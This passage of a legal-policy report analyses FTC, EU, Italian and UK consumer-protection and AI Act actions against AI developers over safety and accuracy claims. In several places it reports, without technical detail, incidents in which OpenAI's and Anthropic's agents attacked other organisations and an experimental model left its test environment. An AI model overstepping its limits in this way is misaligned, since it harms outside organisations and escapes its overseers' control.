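That research could have mattered to a deception case. If OpenAI's own surveys had found that people trusted the answers too much, its warnings about mistakes would have looked inadequate. Sam Altman said he was confident that the company followed the law. The inquiry appears not to have led to a complaint or settlement. The FTC often drops investigations without announcing it, so outsiders can't tell whether this one ended or became part of the current one.

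On 10 September 2025 the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require reports from companies for a study even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, said in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026) that the study would show how firms develop chatbots that young people use "without depressing innovation in AI".

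According to PPC Land, the companies had 45 days to answer questions on subjects that included:

- how they tested for harm before and after release, including red-teaming
- which protections they considered for each age group, such as alerts, human review and parental controls
- how they estimate or verify ages, and what happens when a conversation suggests that the user is a child
- how many complaints they received each month, by topic and age group
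- what their internal research found, and who oversaw it
- their marketing plans, business strategies and presentations to investors.

The FTC also said in its announcement that it wanted to know how the companies use advertising and other representations to inform users and parents about a chatbot's abilities and possible harms. The study therefore covered both what companies said about safety and what they did about it, a year before the current investigation became public. Anthropic did not receive an order.

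In March 2026 Mufarrige still described the study as in progress, and the FTC does not appear to have published any findings since. That isn't unusually slow. In January 2024 the agency ordered OpenAI, Anthropic and three larger technology companies to supply information for a study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and it reported about a year later. Its study of social media and video services took almost four years. Even a finished report may not help a parent choose a chatbot, because the FTC must aggregate or anonymise what the companies submit in confidence. The agency can still open a separate investigation of the same companies.

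### The investigation confirmed on 30 September

The *New York Post* revealed the FTC's investigation on 30 September 2026, and the agency confirmed it the same day. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) says the FTC had opened it that summer. Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) reports that the investigation was already under way when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. If both are right, it began in early summer, and something other than the attack prompted it. BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that a senior official told Reuters that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and that the attack made the matter more urgent. The official did not say what those earlier concerns were.

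The official described the investigation as industry-wide. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) lists METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, among its subjects. METR may be more useful to the FTC as a witness, because it sells no chatbot to consumers and has seen evidence which Anthropic removed from METR's published assessments. The FTC's power to sue non-profits is limited, but it can demand documents from organisations it cannot sue.

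On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents and the companies' safeguarding practices and privacy policies. It planned to send demands to outside AI organisations later.

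According to Walker, by late September the two companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential security incidents, including some that had not been disclosed publicly. Most may turn out to be minor. The FTC will need to know how many were real, when each company found out, and what it was telling customers at that point.

Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. Anthropic was pitching its planned share offering to investors that day. Companies that sell shares to the public generally have to tell investors about serious legal risks, so Anthropic's offering documents may reveal more about the investigation than the FTC does. No further step appears to have become public by early December.

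Neither company replied when Reuters, Axios and CBS News asked for comment on 30 September, though their answers to the state lawsuits suggest what they might argue. A company under investigation has good reason to say little, since the FTC can test any new statement it publishes about its safeguards. OpenAI's decision on 28 September to halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in safety tests, may help it more than a public statement would. Records of that decision could support a claim that the company acts on its test results.

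### Why the requests suggest a deception theory

Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites an ABC News report that the FTC is looking into allegations of "unfair or deceptive acts". That phrase covers almost everything the agency's consumer-protection staff do, so the list of documents is more informative. The FTC has not explained the list, and the uses given below are inferences.

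| Documents requested | Possible use in a deception case | Possible use in an unfairness case |
|---|---|---|
| Security incidents | To show that a statement about safety was untrue | To show injury, or a significant risk of it |
| Safeguarding practices | To compare what the company did with what it said | To show that it could have prevented the harm at reasonable cost |
| Marketing materials | To find the statements and the audience for them | To show why customers took no precautions |
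| Privacy policies | To find promises about customers' data | To show what customers knew about the risk |

The FTC's request for both marketing materials and safeguarding records suggests that it is at least considering a deception case. The marketing materials would show what the companies promised customers, and the safeguarding records would show whether those promises were true. If the agency only wanted to know whether the companies' experiments were dangerous, the incident and safeguarding records would cover most of what it needed.

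This is far from proof, because investigators usually draft a first demand broadly, and an agency that polices advertising routinely asks for ads. The list also comes from a single unnamed source and doesn't show which statements interest the FTC, or whether "marketing materials" includes system cards and safety frameworks. If those documents are included, the agency could test claims that few consumers have read.

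The FTC would then have the same materiality problem that California has with OpenAI's internal tests, and Mufarrige's speech may have made that problem harder to solve. Mufarrige said that privacy is often a "secondary characteristic" of a product, less important to buyers than price or function, and that statements about it may therefore be less likely to be material. OpenAI could argue the same about its test environments. The FTC could answer that it presumes express safety claims to be material. It could also cite a footnote in the speech that makes an exception for products whose makers advertise privacy as a core attribute. Applied to safety, this exception could hurt Anthropic more than OpenAI, because Anthropic has made safety a larger part of its public identity.

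Under Ferguson, the FTC has also challenged statements about protecting people other than the customer. In September 2025 it accused the operators of Pornhub of deceiving users about their efforts to remove child sexual abuse material and sexual content posted without consent. Such material most harms the people shown in it. A developer's claim that it keeps its agents out of other organisations' computers is also about protecting third parties, although a viewer of pornography may have a more direct reason to care whether a video is legal than a ChatGPT user has to care what happens in OpenAI's laboratory.

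### The proposed policy on accuracy

On 1 July, around the time the investigation began, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would apply deception law to AI models' answers. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, had directed the agency to explain how Section 5 applies when developers alter their models' outputs because of state laws.

Under the FTC's theory, as Inside Privacy (2026) summarises it, AI companies have told consumers, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim to give accurate, objective and useful answers. A company may therefore be deceiving consumers if it deliberately designs a system to pursue some other objective and doesn't disclose it. The FTC's examples include changing outputs to advance an ideology, satisfy political or public pressure, or avoid liability under a state law. The FTC treats ordinary hallucinations differently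 because they result from the technology's limits, not a hidden aim.

The FTC singles out Colorado's AI law, which can make AI companies liable if customers' use of their systems has discriminatory results. The FTC believes a developer that adjusts its model to avoid that liability may be misleading users who expected the most accurate answer. It adds that federal law may override state laws that require conduct the agency considers deceptive.

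Developers also steer their models for safety, for example by making a chatbot tell a 15-year-old less about drugs than it tells an adult. The teenager may not know about this objective. A court would probably find that most users expect some limits of this kind, and the FTC's examples are about politics and discrimination. But the proposal covers undisclosed objectives in general, and OpenAI might well change ChatGPT's answers because of the state lawsuits. A clear safety page could protect a developer by telling users about the steering. It would have to be prominent enough to change what they expect, since the FTC says disclosures in the terms of service or fine print are not enough.

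Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue first that no neutral version of a model exists for a developer to distort. After initial training on text, a model is not much use for most tasks, so developers have to choose how it should behave, often by having people rate its answers. A medical classifier can be accurate because the correct diagnoses are known. A single sentence from a chatbot can also be accurate, but the groups think it makes no sense to describe a chatbot's overall behaviour that way, just as it makes no sense for a search engine's ranking.

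Their main legal objection is that these choices are protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media platforms express themselves when they decide which posts to display and how. The groups apply this reasoning to the design of a model, and argue that users also have a right to receive its output. They compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, so any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or carry a disclaimer. The FTC could reply that companies sell chatbots as tools for solving problems. The groups answer that books, films and video games are products too, and the government still can't regulate their content.

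They also object that the proposal is one-sided because it gives "equity" and the correction of "historical injustices" as examples of suspect aims. A later Commission could use the same theory against a model's answers on climate change or vaccines. The standard is also vague enough that officials could use it to pressure developers informally, without bringing a case. That worry seems more serious now that the FTC has demanded documents from two of the largest developers and testimony from executives at one of them.

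The groups argue that the proposal goes beyond Section 5 and that the FTC cannot override state AI laws that Congress has left in place. A policy statement doesn't bind courts, so Colorado could keep enforcing its law unless a judge accepted the FTC's view. The cases against OpenAI under state consumer-protection laws should be even less vulnerable to the FTC's position, because those laws, like the FTC Act, forbid deception.

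The free-speech objection is strong against a general duty to be accurate, but weaker if a company has made a specific promise. A developer that advertised a model as having no political instructions, and then gave it some, would have made a false statement about its product. The groups accept that the FTC may police AI companies' marketing claims, like this one, and their "security representations". The October demands appear to be about such claims and representations, so these objections will give little help to a company that wants to resist them.

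The comment period ended on 31 July. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version, so the proposal shows how the current leadership thinks about deception but is not settled even as agency policy.

### Ferguson's position

In late September, Ferguson suggested that developers should be liable for the harm if agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack somebody, according to BNN Bloomberg. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, describes the warning as holding human operators responsible instead of their tools. Curi adds that Ferguson shares the administration's view that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems.

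Holding OpenAI liable for the July attack seems compatible with Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case. He objected to blaming a toolmaker for what its customers might do, but OpenAI was running the agents itself. The FTC may not be the right body to impose that liability, because its unfairness power covers injuries to consumers and most of the known victims were organisations. People whose information was in the affected datasets might qualify as injured consumers.

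Ferguson also distrusts the companies' warnings. According to Walker, he accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into demanding rules that would serve as a "moat" against smaller competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports similar doubts about companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree to limit AI development. Developers may thus be accused of exaggerating the dangers to politicians while playing them down to customers, and the same company could be doing both. But consumer law barely applies to warnings to politicians, because they are mostly public debate.

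Such remarks carry a small legal risk for the FTC. In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), a federal appeals court threw out an agency order partly because the chairman had given a speech that seemed to prejudge the case. Ferguson has mostly spoken about the industry in general. A comment before an agency hearing that seemed to prejudge Anthropic's or OpenAI's guilt would give that company a ground for appeal.

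### Investigating companies that promise to police themselves

The FTC confirmed the investigation the day after the White House accord. According to Curi, Ferguson co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the force has no statutory authority. The force can ask a developer for records or announce a policy, but it must rely on an agency such as the FTC to compel an answer.

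The government can praise the companies' promises and still investigate them without contradicting itself. The FTC could treat the accord as it treated Safe Harbor, by suing companies that falsely claim to follow it. Trump has called fears about AI a hoax, but has also said that the government can use existing laws against AI companies that cause harm. Curi presents the investigation as one of several steps the administration has taken to show that it is being firm.

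The FTC's independence is a bigger concern. It proposed the accuracy policy because an executive order required it to, and set aside the Rytr order under the administration's AI Action Plan. This record gives little reason to expect the FTC to continue its investigation if the White House decided that the companies had behaved well enough. For now, the White House seems to want pressure on the companies, so the FTC has not faced that choice.

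Ferguson's position on the task force may also affect what companies disclose. The task force has told developers to report incidents to it, and Ferguson, who helps lead it, also heads the agency investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. A cautious lawyer would want to review every report first, which could slow reporting. But if the FTC is allowed to use the reports, a candid report followed by a reassuring statement to customers would be strong evidence of deception.

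Only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have received demands so far, although the investigation is supposedly industry-wide and Meta has also disclosed incidents. The FTC may have started with the companies whose incidents were best known, or it may have sent other demands that haven't leaked. If no other company receives one, OpenAI and Anthropic will be able to argue that the agency singled out developers its chair accuses of seeking protection from competition.

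ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, as calling big technology companies' efforts at self-regulation "a proven failure", and reports that Khan wants Congress to help regulate AI. Yet the FTC's inquiry into OpenAI, which began under Khan, produced no public result in the year and a half before Ferguson took over. The FTC may be slow to act whoever runs it, because it has to find a misleading statement or an injury to consumers.

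The FTC could settle with a consent order that required an outside auditor and a board committee, both of which the companies have already promised. The order would make those steps binding, probably for 20 years, and violating it could bring civil penalties. The FTC publishes a complaint with such an order, so the public would learn which statements it thought were false. If it closes the investigation without a case, the public may never see what the companies' records showed.

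## Italy's DeepSeek case and the European rule on voluntary codes

In the United States, regulators and courts decide case by case whether a voluntary promise was specific enough to mislead people. The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) expressly covers promises in codes of conduct. Each member country applies the directive through its own consumer law. Italy used its version in 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot developer, but that case concerned a weak warning, not a breach of a code of conduct.

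### When breaking a code is misleading

Under Article 6(2)(b), as the European Union enacted it, a company misleads consumers by breaking a commitment in a code it has agreed to follow if:

- the commitment "is not aspirational but is firm"
- it is possible to verify whether the company kept it
- the company has indicated, in its marketing or other dealings with consumers, that the code binds it
- the breach is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision", such as a purchase, that they would not have taken otherwise.

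A court can apply the first two conditions largely by reading the commitment, so it avoids much of the American argument over puffery. The last condition is close to materiality, and whether it is met still depends on the case.

The directive protects the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. If a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as children, authorities consider the average member of that group. They look for the typical reaction, whereas the FTC can act if a claim misleads a significant minority.

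The directive also protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, and it excludes communications aimed mainly at investors. It would not protect a law firm that chose OpenAI because of its security assurances, even though such a firm is among the customers most likely to care about California's allegations.

### Two clauses from Anthropic's policy

It is unclear whether a developer's own safety framework counts as a code of conduct. The directive defines a code as an agreement or set of rules, not imposed by a member state's law, that governs traders who agree to be bound by it. The "code owner" who writes or monitors it can be a single trader, which suggests that a company's own code could qualify. Chiari (2017), writing about corporate responsibility statements, discusses a company adopting its own code alongside it signing a well-known one. But the definition uses the plural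 "traders", so a company could argue that rules it sets only for itself are just company policy.

If a framework does count, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how the rule might work. Its original pause commitment looks firm because it specified both a trigger and a consequence. But the policy required the pause only "implicitly", and Anthropic could argue that an implied commitment is not a firm one. The commitment also seems verifiable, because an authority could compare training records with the protections the policy required. Members of the public could not make that comparison, but a commitment can be verifiable even if checking it requires an official demand for documents.

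If Anthropic had told European subscribers that the policy bound it, and had then kept training when the policy required a pause, an authority could probably have proved the first three conditions. It would still have had to show that the breach was likely to affect subscribers' choices. Anthropic removed the commitment to pause in February 2026, so later training could not breach it.

The current version only recommends RAND Security Level 4 to the industry. An auditor could check much of what the standard requires, but Anthropic has not firmly promised to meet it, so Article 6(2)(b) does not apply. The directive's general ban on misleading practices might apply if Anthropic's marketing implied that the company already met the standard. Like California's SB 53, the European rule gives companies a reason to turn commitments into recommendations.

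### The EU's code for AI developers

The EU's own code for AI developers fits the definition better, because many companies have voluntarily signed the same document. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. A third chapter, on safety and security, is for the few whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk".

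Kroet (2025) reported in August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list included no explanation for the lower number. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and neither Meta nor DeepSeek was on the list.

A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Other developers must explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and can expect more requests for information and access to their models. Both groups have the same legal duties. The AI Office also said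 it would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to implement everything, and that a signatory could withdraw at any time.

A signatory that tells consumers it follows the code and then breaks one of its firm commitments could therefore face action from a national consumer authority as well as the AI Office. No authority appears to have brought such a case. A case would be easiest to win if the broken commitment affected the product itself, because few people choose a chatbot based on its developer's documentation.

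False claims about the code are easier to challenge. European Union law bans some practices outright, including falsely claiming to have signed a code, displaying a quality mark without authorisation, and falsely claiming that a public body has endorsed a code. It also bans false claims that a public or private body has approved a company or product. Authorities do not have to show that any of these practices affected a consumer's choice, whereas the American test always requires the claim to be material.

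A developer that withdrew from the code but kept calling itself a signatory would break the first ban. A developer that signed only one chapter but advertised that it had signed the whole code would arguably break it too. Signatories can truthfully say that the Commission considers the code adequate, but not that the Commission has approved their chatbots.

### The AI Office's first investigations

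The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains that the office can demand documents, get access to models for testing and require developers to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents attacked other organisations. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

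Some legal experts argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude the experimental models involved in these incidents. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. A court may not accept this, because a developer whose model escapes has not offered it to anyone. People familiar with the matter make another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

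The Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies in early December. Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

If the Commission's interpretation holds, the AI Act will suit these incidents better than consumer law does. The Commission would have to show that a company failed to manage a risk, as in its case against X over Grok, rather than that customers relied on a statement about test environments. A shortage of staff may limit how much it can do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

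### DeepSeek's warning to Italian users

The AI Act also requires chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI, a rule in force since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). DeepSeek was already telling users this in 2025, but Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, objected that DeepSeek did not explain clearly enough that its answers could be wrong or invented.

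According to the authority's decision (AGCM, 2025), DeepSeek displayed the line "Generated by AI, for reference only" under the box where users type their questions, and put a similar line in answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Both lines appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian.

DeepSeek argued that these notices were sufficient and that no AI company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations. It had run no advertising campaigns in Italy, so the case was about information it had left out rather than claims it had made about accuracy. The service was free, but PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI to warn users about hallucinations* explains that the AGCM treats choosing a chatbot as a "commercial decision" even if the user pays nothing.

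The AGCM opened the case on 2 April 2025 and, after getting no response from DeepSeek, published the notice in its bulletin that June. DeepSeek offered commitments in September and revised them in November. The details come from the decision and DeepSeek's commitments form, *Formulario impegni* (2025).

| Commitment | What would show a breach |
|---|---|
| A permanent banner in Italian under the question box, telling users always to check answers because they may contain inaccuracies | The banner is missing or says something else |
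| The same warning on the registration page, before the button | The warning is missing |
| A further warning in answers on sensitive subjects | An answer about medicine, law or finance lacks it |
| Terms of use in Italian for users in Italy | A user in Italy sees only English terms |
| Training for staff on Italian consumer law | DeepSeek cannot show that the training took place |
| Technical work to reduce hallucinations | Hard to say, because DeepSeek gave no starting rate, target or test |

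Anyone can check the first four commitments in a browser. The last requires some specific work, such as filtering training data and rewarding the model for avoiding invented answers, but no specific result. DeepSeek could fulfil it by reducing errors from 10 per 100 answers to 9, and the AGCM could not easily verify even that without an agreed way to count errors. Texas demanded more of Pieces, but Pieces, unlike DeepSeek, had advertised an error rate.

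The AGCM considered the new banner effective because it was in Italian, easy to see and linked to fuller terms. It also approved of the word "always" and the explicit mention of inaccuracies. It thought the warnings alone were enough to resolve its objection and welcomed the technical work as an addition. The decision cites no test of whether users notice the banner or check more answers because of it. The effect may be small, as it was for the warnings about a flattering chatbot.

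### How the promises became binding

On 16 December 2025 the AGCM accepted the commitments and made them binding under Article 27(7) of Italy's Consumer Code. It closed the case without deciding whether DeepSeek had broken the law. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the measures and 120 days from notification of the decision to report that it had done so. The commitments have no end date, whereas the US order against Workado lasts 20 years.

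If DeepSeek removes the banner, the AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million. The AGCM would need to prove only that DeepSeek broke its promise, not that the missing banner misled anyone. For repeated breaches, it can suspend the company's business for up to 30 days. It can also reopen the original case if DeepSeek breaks its commitments, if the relevant facts change, or if DeepSeek obtained the decision with incomplete or misleading information.

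Compliance depends first on DeepSeek's own reports, which no outside auditor has to check. The AGCM can test the visible measures itself, and its staff had already used the chatbot while preparing the decision. The AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), published on 30 April, said that the permanent warnings were in place but did not report any change in the number of hallucinations.

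DeepSeek made these promises to a regulator that was already investigating it, so they are closer to a settlement than to a voluntary pledge. The method could still work for AI safety promises. If a regulator doubted a developer's claim that its product alerts parents to danger, the regulator could accept a commitment to publish how often the alerts miss danger every six months, and fine the developer if it didn't publish. As with DeepSeek, a precise commitment would be much easier to enforce than a promise to improve the alerts.

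Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, thought it had jurisdiction over the case. It declined to give the AGCM a requested opinion, arguing that DeepSeek worked like a search engine and came under the Digital Services Act. The AGCM tested the comparison by typing "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. The AGCM also pointed out that the Digital Services Act leaves consumer law in place. This argument is stronger because it applies even to a chatbot that does search the web.

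The AGCM closed similar cases against the French developer Mistral and NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. Mistral had signed the EU's code of practice, so signing evidently does not prevent a consumer authority from opening a case. GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* notes that the DeepSeek decision imposes no duties on other developers but indicates what kind of warning the AGCM considers effective. In November 2026 the authority opened a case against Use AI, another service offering several models, partly over its information about hallucinations. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust* reports that this case should end within 270 days.

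### A stricter rule for environmental promises

Under Article 6(2)(b), an authority can act only after a company breaks its commitment. A newer European rule applies as soon as a company makes a promise, but it covers only certain environmental promises. The European Commission says the rule took effect on 27 September 2026.

Under the version of the directive that the European Union (2026) consolidated on that date, a claim about future environmental performance can be misleading if the company lacks clear, public and verifiable commitments to support it. The company must set out those commitments in a detailed and realistic plan with measurable targets and dates. An independent expert must check progress regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings. As with broken codes, the claim is a breach only if it is also likely to affect a consumer's decision. An airline that advertises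 "carbon neutral by 2040" without such a plan could be in breach today, even if it eventually reaches the goal.

The rule would cover an AI developer's promise to run its data centres on renewable power, but not a promise about the safety of its models. In 2023, OpenAI pledged computing power for a safety team. No independent expert reported publicly on its progress, so Florida had to rely on a magazine article to allege that OpenAI had fallen short. If a similar rule for safety had required yearly targets and a published independent check, customers could have learned of any shortfall much earlier.

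Such a rule would work best for promises about resources, audits and deadlines, which an expert can check. Examples include the White House's December deadlines for hiring auditors and setting up internal teams. The rule would work less well for a promise to keep models under control because, unlike carbon emissions, the risk of a model escaping has no established method of measurement. Some companies might respond by promising nothing. That would be a loss if they would otherwise have kept their promises, but customers would lose little if the companies had no plan for keeping them.

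### Powers in the United Kingdom

The EU's environmental rule came after Brexit and is not part of UK law. But since 6 April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for unfair commercial practices, according to the CMA's *What businesses need to know about unfair commercial practices*. Companies may also have to compensate consumers.

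UK law bans 32 practices outright, including the misuse of code logos, quality marks and endorsements. According to the CMA's *Unfair commercial practices*, the wider rules apply to anything a business does that could affect consumers' decisions. A safety page could therefore fall under them. A developer with worldwide turnover of £10 billion could be fined up to £1 billion, while the FTC generally could not fine it for a first deceptive statement.
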